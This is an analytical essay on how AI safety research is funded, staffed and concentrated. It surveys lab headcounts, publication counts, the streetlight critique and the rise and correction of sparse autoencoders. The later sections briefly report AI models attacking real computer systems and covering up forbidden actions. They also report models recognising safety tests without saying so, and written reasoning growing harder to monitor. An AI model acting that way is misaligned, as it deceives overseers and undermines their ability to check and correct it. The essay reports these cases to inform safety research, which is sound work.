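A dominant funder that wants variety can also create a lot of it quickly. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 named areas, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), and was willing to spend more if it received enough good applications. That averages about $2 million per area, enough for several small teams in each. Researchers still had an incentive to present their ideas as fitting one of the 21 areas.

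Coefficient Giving also supports people who study and criticise the field. It is Transformer's main funder, and it paid for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field by Arb Research. This support is to its credit, but it means few observers of the field are financially independent of Coefficient Giving.

### How many safety researchers work at frontier labs?

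Estimates of the labs' share vary widely because people disagree about who counts as a safety researcher. Olson wrote in March 2026 that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's total as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200, and xAI reportedly had two or three. The count has no definition of a safety job, which could mean anything from studying alignment to removing abusive content.

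A 2025 list of technical safety organisations included about 620 people, of whom about 90, or 15%, worked at frontier labs. If the labs instead had 373 safety staff, as Olson estimated, their share of the field would be about 41%.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at the labs, work on what it calls *iterative alignment*, repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its behaviour. Counting them as safety researchers would raise the labs' share of safety researchers to about half. But much of their work also makes a product more pleasant to use, so some people would call it ordinary product development. These estimates all leave out some university safety researchers, so the labs' true shares are probably lower.

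### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It included technical work that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused on a large scale. It assigned each paper to the one category that fitted best.

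They also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its products more useful. The last column of the table summarizes their answers.

| Research area | Papers | The companies' incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Strong, because it makes models more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network by its internal computations) | 19 | Mixed, because it attracts talented staff but customers seldom notice it |
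| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong, because it allows companies to sell AI for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong, because regulators increasingly expect them |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak, because it may make AI agents less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | Strong, because customers want reliable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak, because it is a long-term bet |
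| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate, because it can help with privacy law and reputation |
| Model organisms (small models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | Weak, because it could alarm the public or create legal liability |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed, because it is useful but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control | 0 | Weak, because it brings little publicity and doesn't improve the product |

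Ana's topic is the largest, and a company that hired her could expect a better product. Ben's topic belongs to safety by design, which Delaney and colleagues expect companies to keep neglecting, along with model organisms and the safety of interacting AI systems.

The pattern fits the idea that companies favour safety research that also helps their business, but there are exceptions. Honesty is commercially valuable but had only three papers. Interpretability was the second-largest area, although its commercial benefits are indirect and companies may worry that progress will encourage regulation. Delaney and colleagues suggest that its popularity may have more to do with the values and history of Anthropic, which produced most of the interpretability papers. Anthropic researchers also pioneered work on model organisms, despite the poor incentives.

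Researchers' beliefs about what will work can also explain why some areas are small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long promoted theoretical safety work, moved away from that work because its leaders no longer expected results in time. Government money can keep such areas going. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, an area close to the work Ben wants to do.

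The count misses a lot of company research. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and arXiv, where they looked for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They therefore missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting AI systems, including *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the data lacked about half of the company's interpretability papers from the period. Including them would make the research look even more concentrated in the two largest areas.

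Unpublished work is a bigger problem. A company may keep secret a defence against hostile users so that attackers can't study it, or a training method so that competitors can't use it. Robustness may therefore receive much more attention than ten papers suggest. Delaney and colleagues studied incentives partly to compensate for this, but a company may not act on its incentives.

### After a product is released

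Delaney and colleagues considered only research on developing safe systems, not research on what happens once people use them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers both. The team started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and selected those about safety and reliability.

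They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. The companies gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, and there was little research on risks in areas such as healthcare and finance. The study's "alignment" category includes most further training of a model, so it mixes safety work with work that mainly improves products. Like Delaney and colleagues, the researchers could count only what the companies had published.

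Published papers are also a poor guide to how much a company cares about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind by title, and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But readers pointed out that the count had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment website. They also noted that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which can make safety look like a larger share of their work than it is.

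### The field as a whole

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers companies, universities and non-profits together. Its compilers went through arXiv papers on alignment, Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter, and then sorted what they found into dozens of agendas. Adding up the outputs they list under each agenda gives these totals:

| Type of work | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
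| Shaping or controlling behaviour, mostly without examining a model's internals | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems, and whose values they should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to help align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The first three rows contain nearly four-fifths of the outputs, and most of that work studies or modifies existing models. The field also supports many small agendas. Control research, which had no papers in the earlier count of company research, has 22 outputs here. The two counts cover different organisations, so the difference doesn't show that companies have taken up control research.

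Counting people instead of outputs would give a very different picture. The agendas for iterative alignment during and after a model's main training have 18 outputs, about 2% of the total, but the review estimates that more than 500 people work on them. *Weak-to-strong generalization*, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones, has four outputs and an estimated 2 to 20 people. A list of papers therefore shows very little of the labs' largest safety effort, if iterative alignment counts as safety.

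The agendas are also unevenly spread across the problems they are meant to solve. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 of them to the difficulty of specifying human values and only six to *corrigibility*, the problem of building a capable system that will let people correct it or shut it down. However, the list of problems comes from one school of thought about alignment, and one good agenda may be worth more than several poor ones.

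The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they mostly capture work that is easy to turn into a paper. They left out policy and most misuse research. The company AE Studio found that its entry gave made-up titles for real work, so some details are unreliable, though a few such mistakes would hardly change the totals.

### Does working at a lab distort researchers' judgment?

Some people in AI safety believe that frontier labs employ more than half of the field's talent, and that this affects opinions throughout the field. A researcher whose employer is racing to build more capable models may find it easier to believe that alignment is manageable and that the company is on course to solve it. Researchers elsewhere hear these views from colleagues they respect, and many hope to work at a lab one day. On this view, it might be better for several established disciplines to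 study AI risk separately, even if their methods are less suitable, because a company would find it harder to influence them all.

Selection could have the same effect without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of all safety researchers think the labs are acting recklessly, but only one in five of them would take a job at one, compared with four in five of the rest. If the labs hire at random from those willing, 80% of their safety staff will think the labs are acting responsibly. Outsiders who assume lab staff are representative of the field would then conclude that 80% of safety researchers hold this view, when only half do.

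A former OpenAI employee gave more direct evidence that employers influence the choice of topics. The employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would make the company look, and that the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Researchers who expected trouble in review had less reason to start a project. This is one anonymous account, but it describes how publication rules can change research before anyone writes a paper.

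In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public accounts aren't enough to tell who is right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has made others at the company less willing to disagree openly about safety.

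People who defend working at a lab point out that labs have the models. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced systems. Labs also have the computing power to test a method at full scale, and they can put it into use. Training from human feedback began as safety research, and companies adopted it widely because it also made their models more helpful. An equally good method from a university might never reach a product.

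Not all lab researchers simply follow commercial incentives. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said there was still room then for research with no commercial use, though he suspected that it had since become harder to protect. Anthropic's work on model organisms is another example. A company with safety-minded staff may also behave better than one without them, but one of Finke's readers argued that safety teams make dangerous companies look respectable, which makes them harder to shut down.

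The case for working at a lab is stronger for some topics than for others. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, so universities are well placed to do that work. Ben needs a secure salary more than he needs a frontier model. Ana has more to gain from a lab, since methods for training on human feedback may behave differently in the most capable systems. But she might be disappointed, because some lab employees told Transformer that they had little more access to models than academics do.

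Outside researchers have the most difficulty studying how AI behaves in everyday use, because companies hold the records. Strauss and colleagues argue that software for monitoring language models now makes it practical to give researchers standardised access to such data. They add that companies will probably need legal protection before they agree.

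## Does safety research gather where progress is easiest to show?

Funders and mentors, like employers, look for signs of progress, and some safety problems produce them much faster than others. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that this has filled the field with people working on the wrong problems. He compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. The *streetlight effect* means searching where progress is easy to see instead of where the answer is likely to be.

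### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, entering AI safety through a fellowship or a small grant. Alice studies *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. For example, a system guarding a diamond might know that a thief has taken it and left a photograph in front of the camera. After a few months, Alice understands why the problem is so hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to AI policy.

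Bob studies *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. After the same few months he has some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks work like Bob's does nothing to solve the problems that very capable AI would pose. But Bob's results are easy to see, while the work's effect on humanity's survival is hard to measure.

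Research can concentrate on easier problems even if nobody sets out to favour them. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easier problems. In each funding round, 80% of those on easier problems can show enough progress to continue, compared with 50% of those on hard problems. After three rounds, about 26 people remain on easier problems and six on hard ones, so four-fifths of the survivors work on easier ones. If the next 100 newcomers choose topics in the same proportions as the survivors, 94% of those remaining after three more rounds will work on easier problems.

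A field can shift toward problems where progress is easiest to show even if no one is herding. Alice leaves because she has concluded for herself that she can't make progress, and she doesn't join Bob. It would be herding if she still believed in her problem but dropped it because her grant ran out, or if newcomers doubted Bob's approach but chose it because it gets funded.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, and claims that researchers also flinch from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system able to tamper with its sensors could hide its failures, so people couldn't learn from them by trial and error. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on sensors at all, but within seconds she sees no way to start and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by saying that the easier problem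 will help a little, or that future AI systems will solve the harder one.

He makes a different claim about frontier labs. In his account, the head of a company wants to be first to build AGI but needs a safety strategy. One expert believes alignment is so difficult that a company racing to build AGI could not achieve it. Another holds views that someone could, with some effort, read as permission to race. The company adopts the second expert's views because they are convenient, and interprets them as even more favorable to racing than the expert intended.

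A longer grant might have kept Alice on her problem, but it wouldn't help Carol, who never seriously started, and it wouldn't change which theory suits the company. Each claim also needs different evidence. Funders' records could show whether people on hard problems leave sooner, but flinching happens in a person's head. Wentworth says that anyone who flinches can always find another justification, so a researcher accused of flinching can't show that they simply disagree. He admits that the accusation is unfair to the people he describes, and apologises to them.

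### When easy problems are the right ones

Wentworth assumes his main premise, that most safety research misses the important problems. He links to other essays that argue for it and asks critics to respond there. He also concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. The story of Alice and Bob therefore can't show that the field has made a mistake, but it does explain why the popularity of a problem within the field is poor evidence that it is the right one to work on.

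A critical review published with the post replies that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. Suppose solving a hard problem would be worth 100 and a year's work has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving it, so the year is worth 0.1 on average. If solving an easier problem is worth 5 and a year's work has a one-in-ten chance, the year is worth 0.5, five times as much. But if the chance of solving the hard problem is really one in 100, a year spent on it is worth 1, twice as much as a year on the easier problem. Nobody knows these chances to within a factor of ten, so people with the same goal can reasonably disagree about which problem to work on.

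Working where progress is easiest to show also makes more sense if nobody knows which problems matter most. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and a researcher who refuses to leave a hard problem may spend years on one that turns out not to matter. This can waste as much of a field's talent as avoiding hard problems does. Several theoretical agendas prominent in the late 2010s have made little progress since.

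The same review repeats OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth's answer to this objection was that in alignment, the poor work also attracts the most followers. But that happened in AI more generally too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because making a model bigger didn't seem like a new idea. The field was wrong about scaling for a while, and the people who were right still made progress.

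Wentworth puts much of the blame on recruitment. He thinks newcomers come mainly from effective altruism clubs at ordinary universities, and that the hard problems need roughly the technical knowledge of someone with a physics PhD and some research experience. The reviewer says he is wrong about the backgrounds of fellows at the training programme MATS. Only about a fifth of them were undergraduates at the time, and about half of those it accepted already had jobs. This weakens his account of who joins the field, but selection could still favour work where progress is easy to show, since funders can also lose patience with researchers who have strong technical backgrounds.

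### When safety work also makes a better product

Even that reviewer agrees that people at frontier labs have incentives to think alignment is easy. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes a much longer case in *What just happened?* (2026). In the mid-2010s, he writes, alignment researchers began to justify projects more by their likely effect on how AI turns out and less by whether they deepened understanding. The future could unfold in so many ways that a clever person can usually find one in which their favourite project helps. For researchers at the labs, that project was often one that made language models more capable.

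One example is WebGPT, a system OpenAI was developing in 2021 that could search the internet. Colleagues described it as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model with access to facts would be more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

He also criticises arguments about an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that could allow AI to improve suddenly and dangerously. Some safety researchers argued that progress now would use up the easy advances and make later progress slower. People applied this reasoning to better algorithms, investment and public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Ngo points out that if safety researchers find reasons to speed up every ingredient of AI progress, nothing will be left to limit it.

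Unlike Bob's results in Wentworth's story, which are visible but useless, training from human feedback produced visible results because it was useful. Ngo complains that it was useful mainly for building products. A funder who checked whether research worked would reject Bob's work but still fund the work behind ChatGPT.

Ngo saw some of these events and includes himself in the criticism, since he joined OpenAI largely for the prestige and influence that came with it. His account is more reliable about what people did than about their motives, because a researcher who sincerely believed that safety work needed capable models to study would have behaved in much the same way. Ngo also accepts that Paul Christiano, whose arguments did most to bring about the shift, was right that AI would improve more gradually than pessimists expected and that AGI could come from existing kinds of methods.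 If it can, the pragmatists were at least studying the right kind of system.

A reply to the essay describes the opposite choice. In early 2023, members of the research group ACS discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write down their reasoning. They published none of these ideas and continued with theoretical work. According to the reply, they got almost no credit for this restraint, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. This is a real example of what happens to Alice, though it is one group's account of its own difficulties, and groups struggle for many reasons.

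### What alignment researchers say about their field

In 2024, the company AE Studio asked alignment researchers whether they thought their field was succeeding. About 125 people took part, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. AE Studio offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first giving their own view and later predicting the community's.

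According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio later wrote in an open letter that fewer than one in ten respondents expected current methods to succeed in time.

The letter calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", which overstates their seniority. About 18% were leading or helping to lead an organisation, but most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. A sample of forum readers also leaves out many safety researchers at universities and companies who don't follow the forums.

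The answer about coverage is close to a complaint about herding. But when the same people rated research directions, they rated evaluations and interpretability highest and theoretical work lowest. These opinions are compatible, since they seem to have wanted the field to try more approaches while believing the popular ones were best.

Respondents were also good at predicting how the community would rate the research directions, unlike the language researchers surveyed in 2022, who had badly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling. A mistaken belief about colleagues' tastes therefore probably doesn't explain why interpretability is popular. Alignment researchers weren't good at predicting each other's views in general, though. For example, most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did.

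AE Studio suspects that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress in these areas is direct, measurable and prestigious. This is a milder form of Wentworth's argument. However, the ratings don't show why people prefer these areas, and AE Studio has a stake in the answer because it works on approaches it considers neglected.

Some researchers have since become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. If they are right, the work where progress was easiest to show was also the work that was needed, or close to it.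 The same article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody yet knows which research will turn out to matter most for safety, so it is hard to settle whether the whole field is looking in the wrong place. A single research tool makes a better test. Between 2023 and 2025, many interpretability researchers worked on one tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, and some of them then checked whether it was useful.

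Wentworth thinks better of interpretability than of most safety research. In the discussion of his post, he said that most interpretability work was poor, often because of the streetlight effect, but that the field might plausibly deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as he expected. If the streetlight effect was strong even in interpretability, it probably affects other areas too.

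While a language model processes text, it represents each fragment as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number can correspond to more than one concept. In an early image-recognition network, for example, researchers found a unit, or *neuron*, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and that these patterns overlap.

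Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts, which it stores as these patterns:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−½, √3/2)
- bridge: (−½, −√3/2)

All three concepts affect the first neuron, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The activations (1, 0) could mean "cat" at strength 1, or "cat" at strength 2 with "car" and "bridge" at strength 1 each, because both combinations add up to the same two numbers. The first reading is simpler, and it is more likely to be right if only a few concepts are relevant at any moment.

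A sparse autoencoder looks for simple readings of this kind without knowing the patterns in advance. It is a small neural network that turns the activations x into a much longer list of concept strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

W, V, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training adjusts them to make the following total as small as possible:

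|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second part is a penalty on the total strength of the concepts, weighted by λ. In the example, both readings rebuild (1, 0) perfectly, but "cat" alone has a penalty of λ and the alternative has a penalty of 4λ. Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of possible concepts, but typically only tens or hundreds are active at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate each concept most strongly and try to name it.

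Sparse autoencoders suited newcomers well. A student could train one on a small language model with a single graphics card and see results within days. Researchers compared versions on two scores, the error in rebuilding the activations and the number of concepts active at once. Improving one score without worsening the other was enough for a paper. The work also taught engineering skills that AI companies pay for, so it was a fairly safe choice even for people who might later leave safety research.

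But the two scores measure how well an autoencoder performs its task, not whether it helps anyone understand a model or whether that understanding makes the model safer.

### From small models to millions of concepts

In autumn 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable concepts in small language models. Anthropic's model had a single layer. In May 2024, Anthropic reported finding millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, which it was then selling. One concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers turned up its strength, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

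OpenAI followed in June with an autoencoder with 16 million concepts for GPT-4. That summer, Google DeepMind released more than 400 trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so newcomers no longer had to train their own. A growing number of papers proposed new versions of autoencoders and new ways to score them.

In an early test, OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder's list of concepts was evidently missing much of what the model was doing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) discussed this and other weaknesses. The people who knew the method best were raising these doubts openly, including Lee Sharkey, who had helped to develop it, and his co-authors at Anthropic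 and Google DeepMind.

### Google DeepMind tests its own tool

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the results of a more practical test. The team wanted to detect harmful user requests, including kinds that were not in the detector's training data. It hoped that a detector built from meaningful concepts would work better on unfamiliar cases.

The team compared detectors built from an autoencoder's concepts with a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder-based detectors did worse, and training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Other groups also got disappointing results. In a Stanford test of ways to steer a model's behaviour, telling the model what to do worked better than using sparse autoencoders.

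The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders. It still considered them useful for some purposes, such as finding flaws in a dataset, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

Linear probes are older than sparse autoencoders, so researchers could have run a comparison like this in 2023. Instead, they spent well over a year mostly improving the two scores that were easy to calculate, as we would expect if Wentworth is right. A reasonable defence is that the first autoencoders were crude, and if they had failed the test in 2023, their supporters could have said that better ones would pass. A new method, like Ben's system of logical rules, needs some time to develop before it can be compared fairly with a mature one.

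DeepMind's team had released the 400 autoencoders itself, so it was publishing evidence against an approach it had invested in. Its members could also change direction without looking for a new grant. A student halfway through a short fellowship on sparse autoencoders had much less freedom to do so, and the quickest paper to finish was still one with slightly better scores.

### Those who carried on

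The negative results did not persuade everyone to stop working on sparse autoencoders. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the critics had tested the wrong use. Someone who already knows what to look for, such as harmful requests, can collect examples and train a probe directly. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what is in the data, because it can suggest concepts to look for.

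Anthropic also continued, and in the same week as DeepMind's announcement it published a study that used relatives of the sparse autoencoder to trace the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach its answers. The study found, among other things, that the model chose a rhyming word before it began writing the line that ended with that word. Such a finding is hard to score, but it is the kind of thing interpretability researchers had set out to learn.

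Gao kept the goal of fully understanding neural networks but changed the method. He and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the connections were zero, so that the models would be easier to understand from the start. His essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) replied to colleagues who had given up on full understanding.

### The pragmatic turn

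In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks over the previous year. The team now chose problems that seemed important for AGI to go well, favoured those where its skills gave it an advantage, and measured its progress by experiment.

In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described one of the examples that had influenced him. Anthropic's researchers worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might behave well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests, so they used interpretability tools to suppress that recognition and see whether its behaviour changed. The experiment answered a question that mattered to a company about to release a model, and it did not require understanding the whole network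 first.

The team measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. These tasks can also create a streetlight effect by drawing research toward what is easy to measure. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical response on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the new approach as an awkward hybrid of two others. Some researchers bet that full understanding will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, while others care only about improving a chosen measure by any method. In the hybrid, researchers keep their favourite interpretability tools but judge them by the measure. They have no special reason to start with those tools if only the measure counts, and the measure may miss understanding if that counts as well.

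Each side in this dispute can accuse the other of streetlighting, or working where progress is easiest to show. To a pragmatist, researchers were streetlighting when they worked to improve an autoencoder's scores, and they stopped when they tested it on a practical problem, where success was harder to show. To someone with Wentworth's priorities, full understanding was the hard problem, and the pragmatists have left it for work that shows results sooner. The accusation doesn't settle which side is right, because they disagree about which research matters most for safety.

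Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to describe how models think.

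Lindsey's reasons are mostly about changes in AI systems. Claude and other systems had misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, the need for tools that inspect a model's internal activity becomes more urgent.

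These reasons differ from those DeepMind's team gave in March 2025, after a simple probe beat its main tool. Because the two teams reached a similar conclusion for different reasons, they are less likely to be copying each other, though each certainly read the other's work. But both also work for companies that need to investigate incidents and reassure the public. Interpretability used to bring its employers only indirect benefits. Work that explains last month's incident is much easier to justify to a manager than a ten-year attempt to understand everything, even if both are worth doing.

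### Was the original diagnosis wrong?

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire doubts that researchers needed sparse autoencoders as much as they thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and he says it convinced him too. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that made sense.

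Cammarata blames the design of that network and the weak tools researchers used to study it. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He reports that most neurons in language models are understandable too. If he is right, researchers could have studied neurons directly, and many of them instead spent years building tools for a problem that mostly didn't exist.

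This would come close to an information cascade. A few striking examples, such as the neuron for cats and cars, persuaded the first researchers, and later ones took superposition as established and built on it. They could have checked more neurons themselves, but they had little reason to because they believed neurons were hopeless.

Cammarata presents his conclusion as a working hypothesis, and his employer, which sells interpretability, benefits from good news about the subject. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the evidence interesting. In one of Goodfire's experiments, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. But nobody outside the frontier labs can tell whether the results apply to the labs' unpublished designs. testingthewaters also recalls that interpretability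 was supposed to warn people about how a model might behave in unforeseen situations, which is harder than explaining what a neuron does on familiar text.

### A correction, or the next crowd?

The rush to sparse autoencoders was herding only if people joined it despite believing that something else was more promising, and there is little sign that they did. In AE Studio's survey, which took place in the middle of the boom, respondents rated interpretability as one of the two most promising areas. They were rating the whole area and not this one tool, but their answers don't suggest that they privately doubted it. Most people who joined probably did so out of conviction, helped by free software, quick results and the example of three famous companies.

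The correction matters because much of that conviction was second-hand. Less than two years after the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular, leading researchers had tested the method against a simpler one, published a result that embarrassed them, and changed their plans. A comparable reversal on neural networks took decades. The episode is less reassuring about fashionable research agendas than about fashionable tools, because researchers can test a sparse autoencoder in a few weeks, while an entire approach to alignment may have no decisive test until very capable systems exist.

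It is less clear how far the correction spread beyond the leading teams. A funder could find out by checking how many of the people who wrote their first paper on sparse autoencoders in 2024 switched topics after March 2025, and what they switched to.

The leading interpretability teams took different directions. DeepMind's researchers chose practical problems, Gao's group trained simpler networks, Goodfire went back to studying neurons, and Anthropic developed several new tools. The field's methods look more varied at the end of 2026 than in 2024, but its aims may have narrowed, because two of the strongest teams now aim for results within a year or two rather than full understanding.

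A few researchers are already working on one of Anthropic's new tools, the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. It estimates how small changes in the model's activity there would affect what comes later, and averages the estimates over many positions in a text. Researchers soon published an improvement, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, then introduced the J++ lens, which adopts that improvement, sorts similar activations into groups and makes a separate estimate for each group. It finds the concepts that a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

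The J++ lens came from a fellowship project, and its code and an online demonstration are free. Anyone can substitute it for the old lens and compare scores. The same conditions made sparse autoencoders so attractive to newcomers. But the appearance of three lenses in a few months may just be the normal improvement of a useful tool, and three are far too few to show that researchers are crowding into this work.

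Another Anthropic tool turns a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so, as with the sparse autoencoder, a good score doesn't guarantee a true or useful explanation.

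This time, the first paper included a practical test. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents with the rival tools.

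## How varied should safety research be, and what would widen it?

Five teams want to find a way to keep very capable AI systems safe. They know of five approaches, and each has a 30% chance of being *sound*, meaning it would work if a team developed it well. A team has a 50% chance of making a sound approach work and no chance with an unsound one.

If five teams each take a different approach, each succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. If all five take the same approach, at least one will almost certainly make it work if it is sound, but there is a 70% chance that it isn't, so their chance of success is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 29%.

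Spreading out helps less if the approaches tend to fail together, as they would if they all assumed that future AI systems will resemble today's. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach has a 60% chance of being sound when it is true and no chance otherwise, each still has a 30% chance overall. But spreading the teams now gives only a 42% chance of success, because half the time the assumption is false and all five approaches fail. Concentrating the teams on one approach works better if it is far more promising than the rest, for example if it has a 70% chance of being sound and the others have 10% each.

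| Prospects | One team on each approach | Four on one approach, one on another | All five on one approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 56% | 39% | 29% |
| Equal, with a shared assumption | 42% | 35% | 29% |
| One strong favourite | 47% | 67% | 68% |

Even with a strong favourite, moving one of the five teams to a long shot lowers the chance of success by less than a percentage point. The second team on the favourite raises that chance by 17.5 points, but the fifth raises it by only 2.2. A sixth team would add 1.1 points on the favourite and 1.6 on a long shot, so a field with more than five teams should start to spread out even in this case. The exception is an approach that needs a critical mass, where the fifth team may matter more than the second.

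### Hedging against a shared mistake

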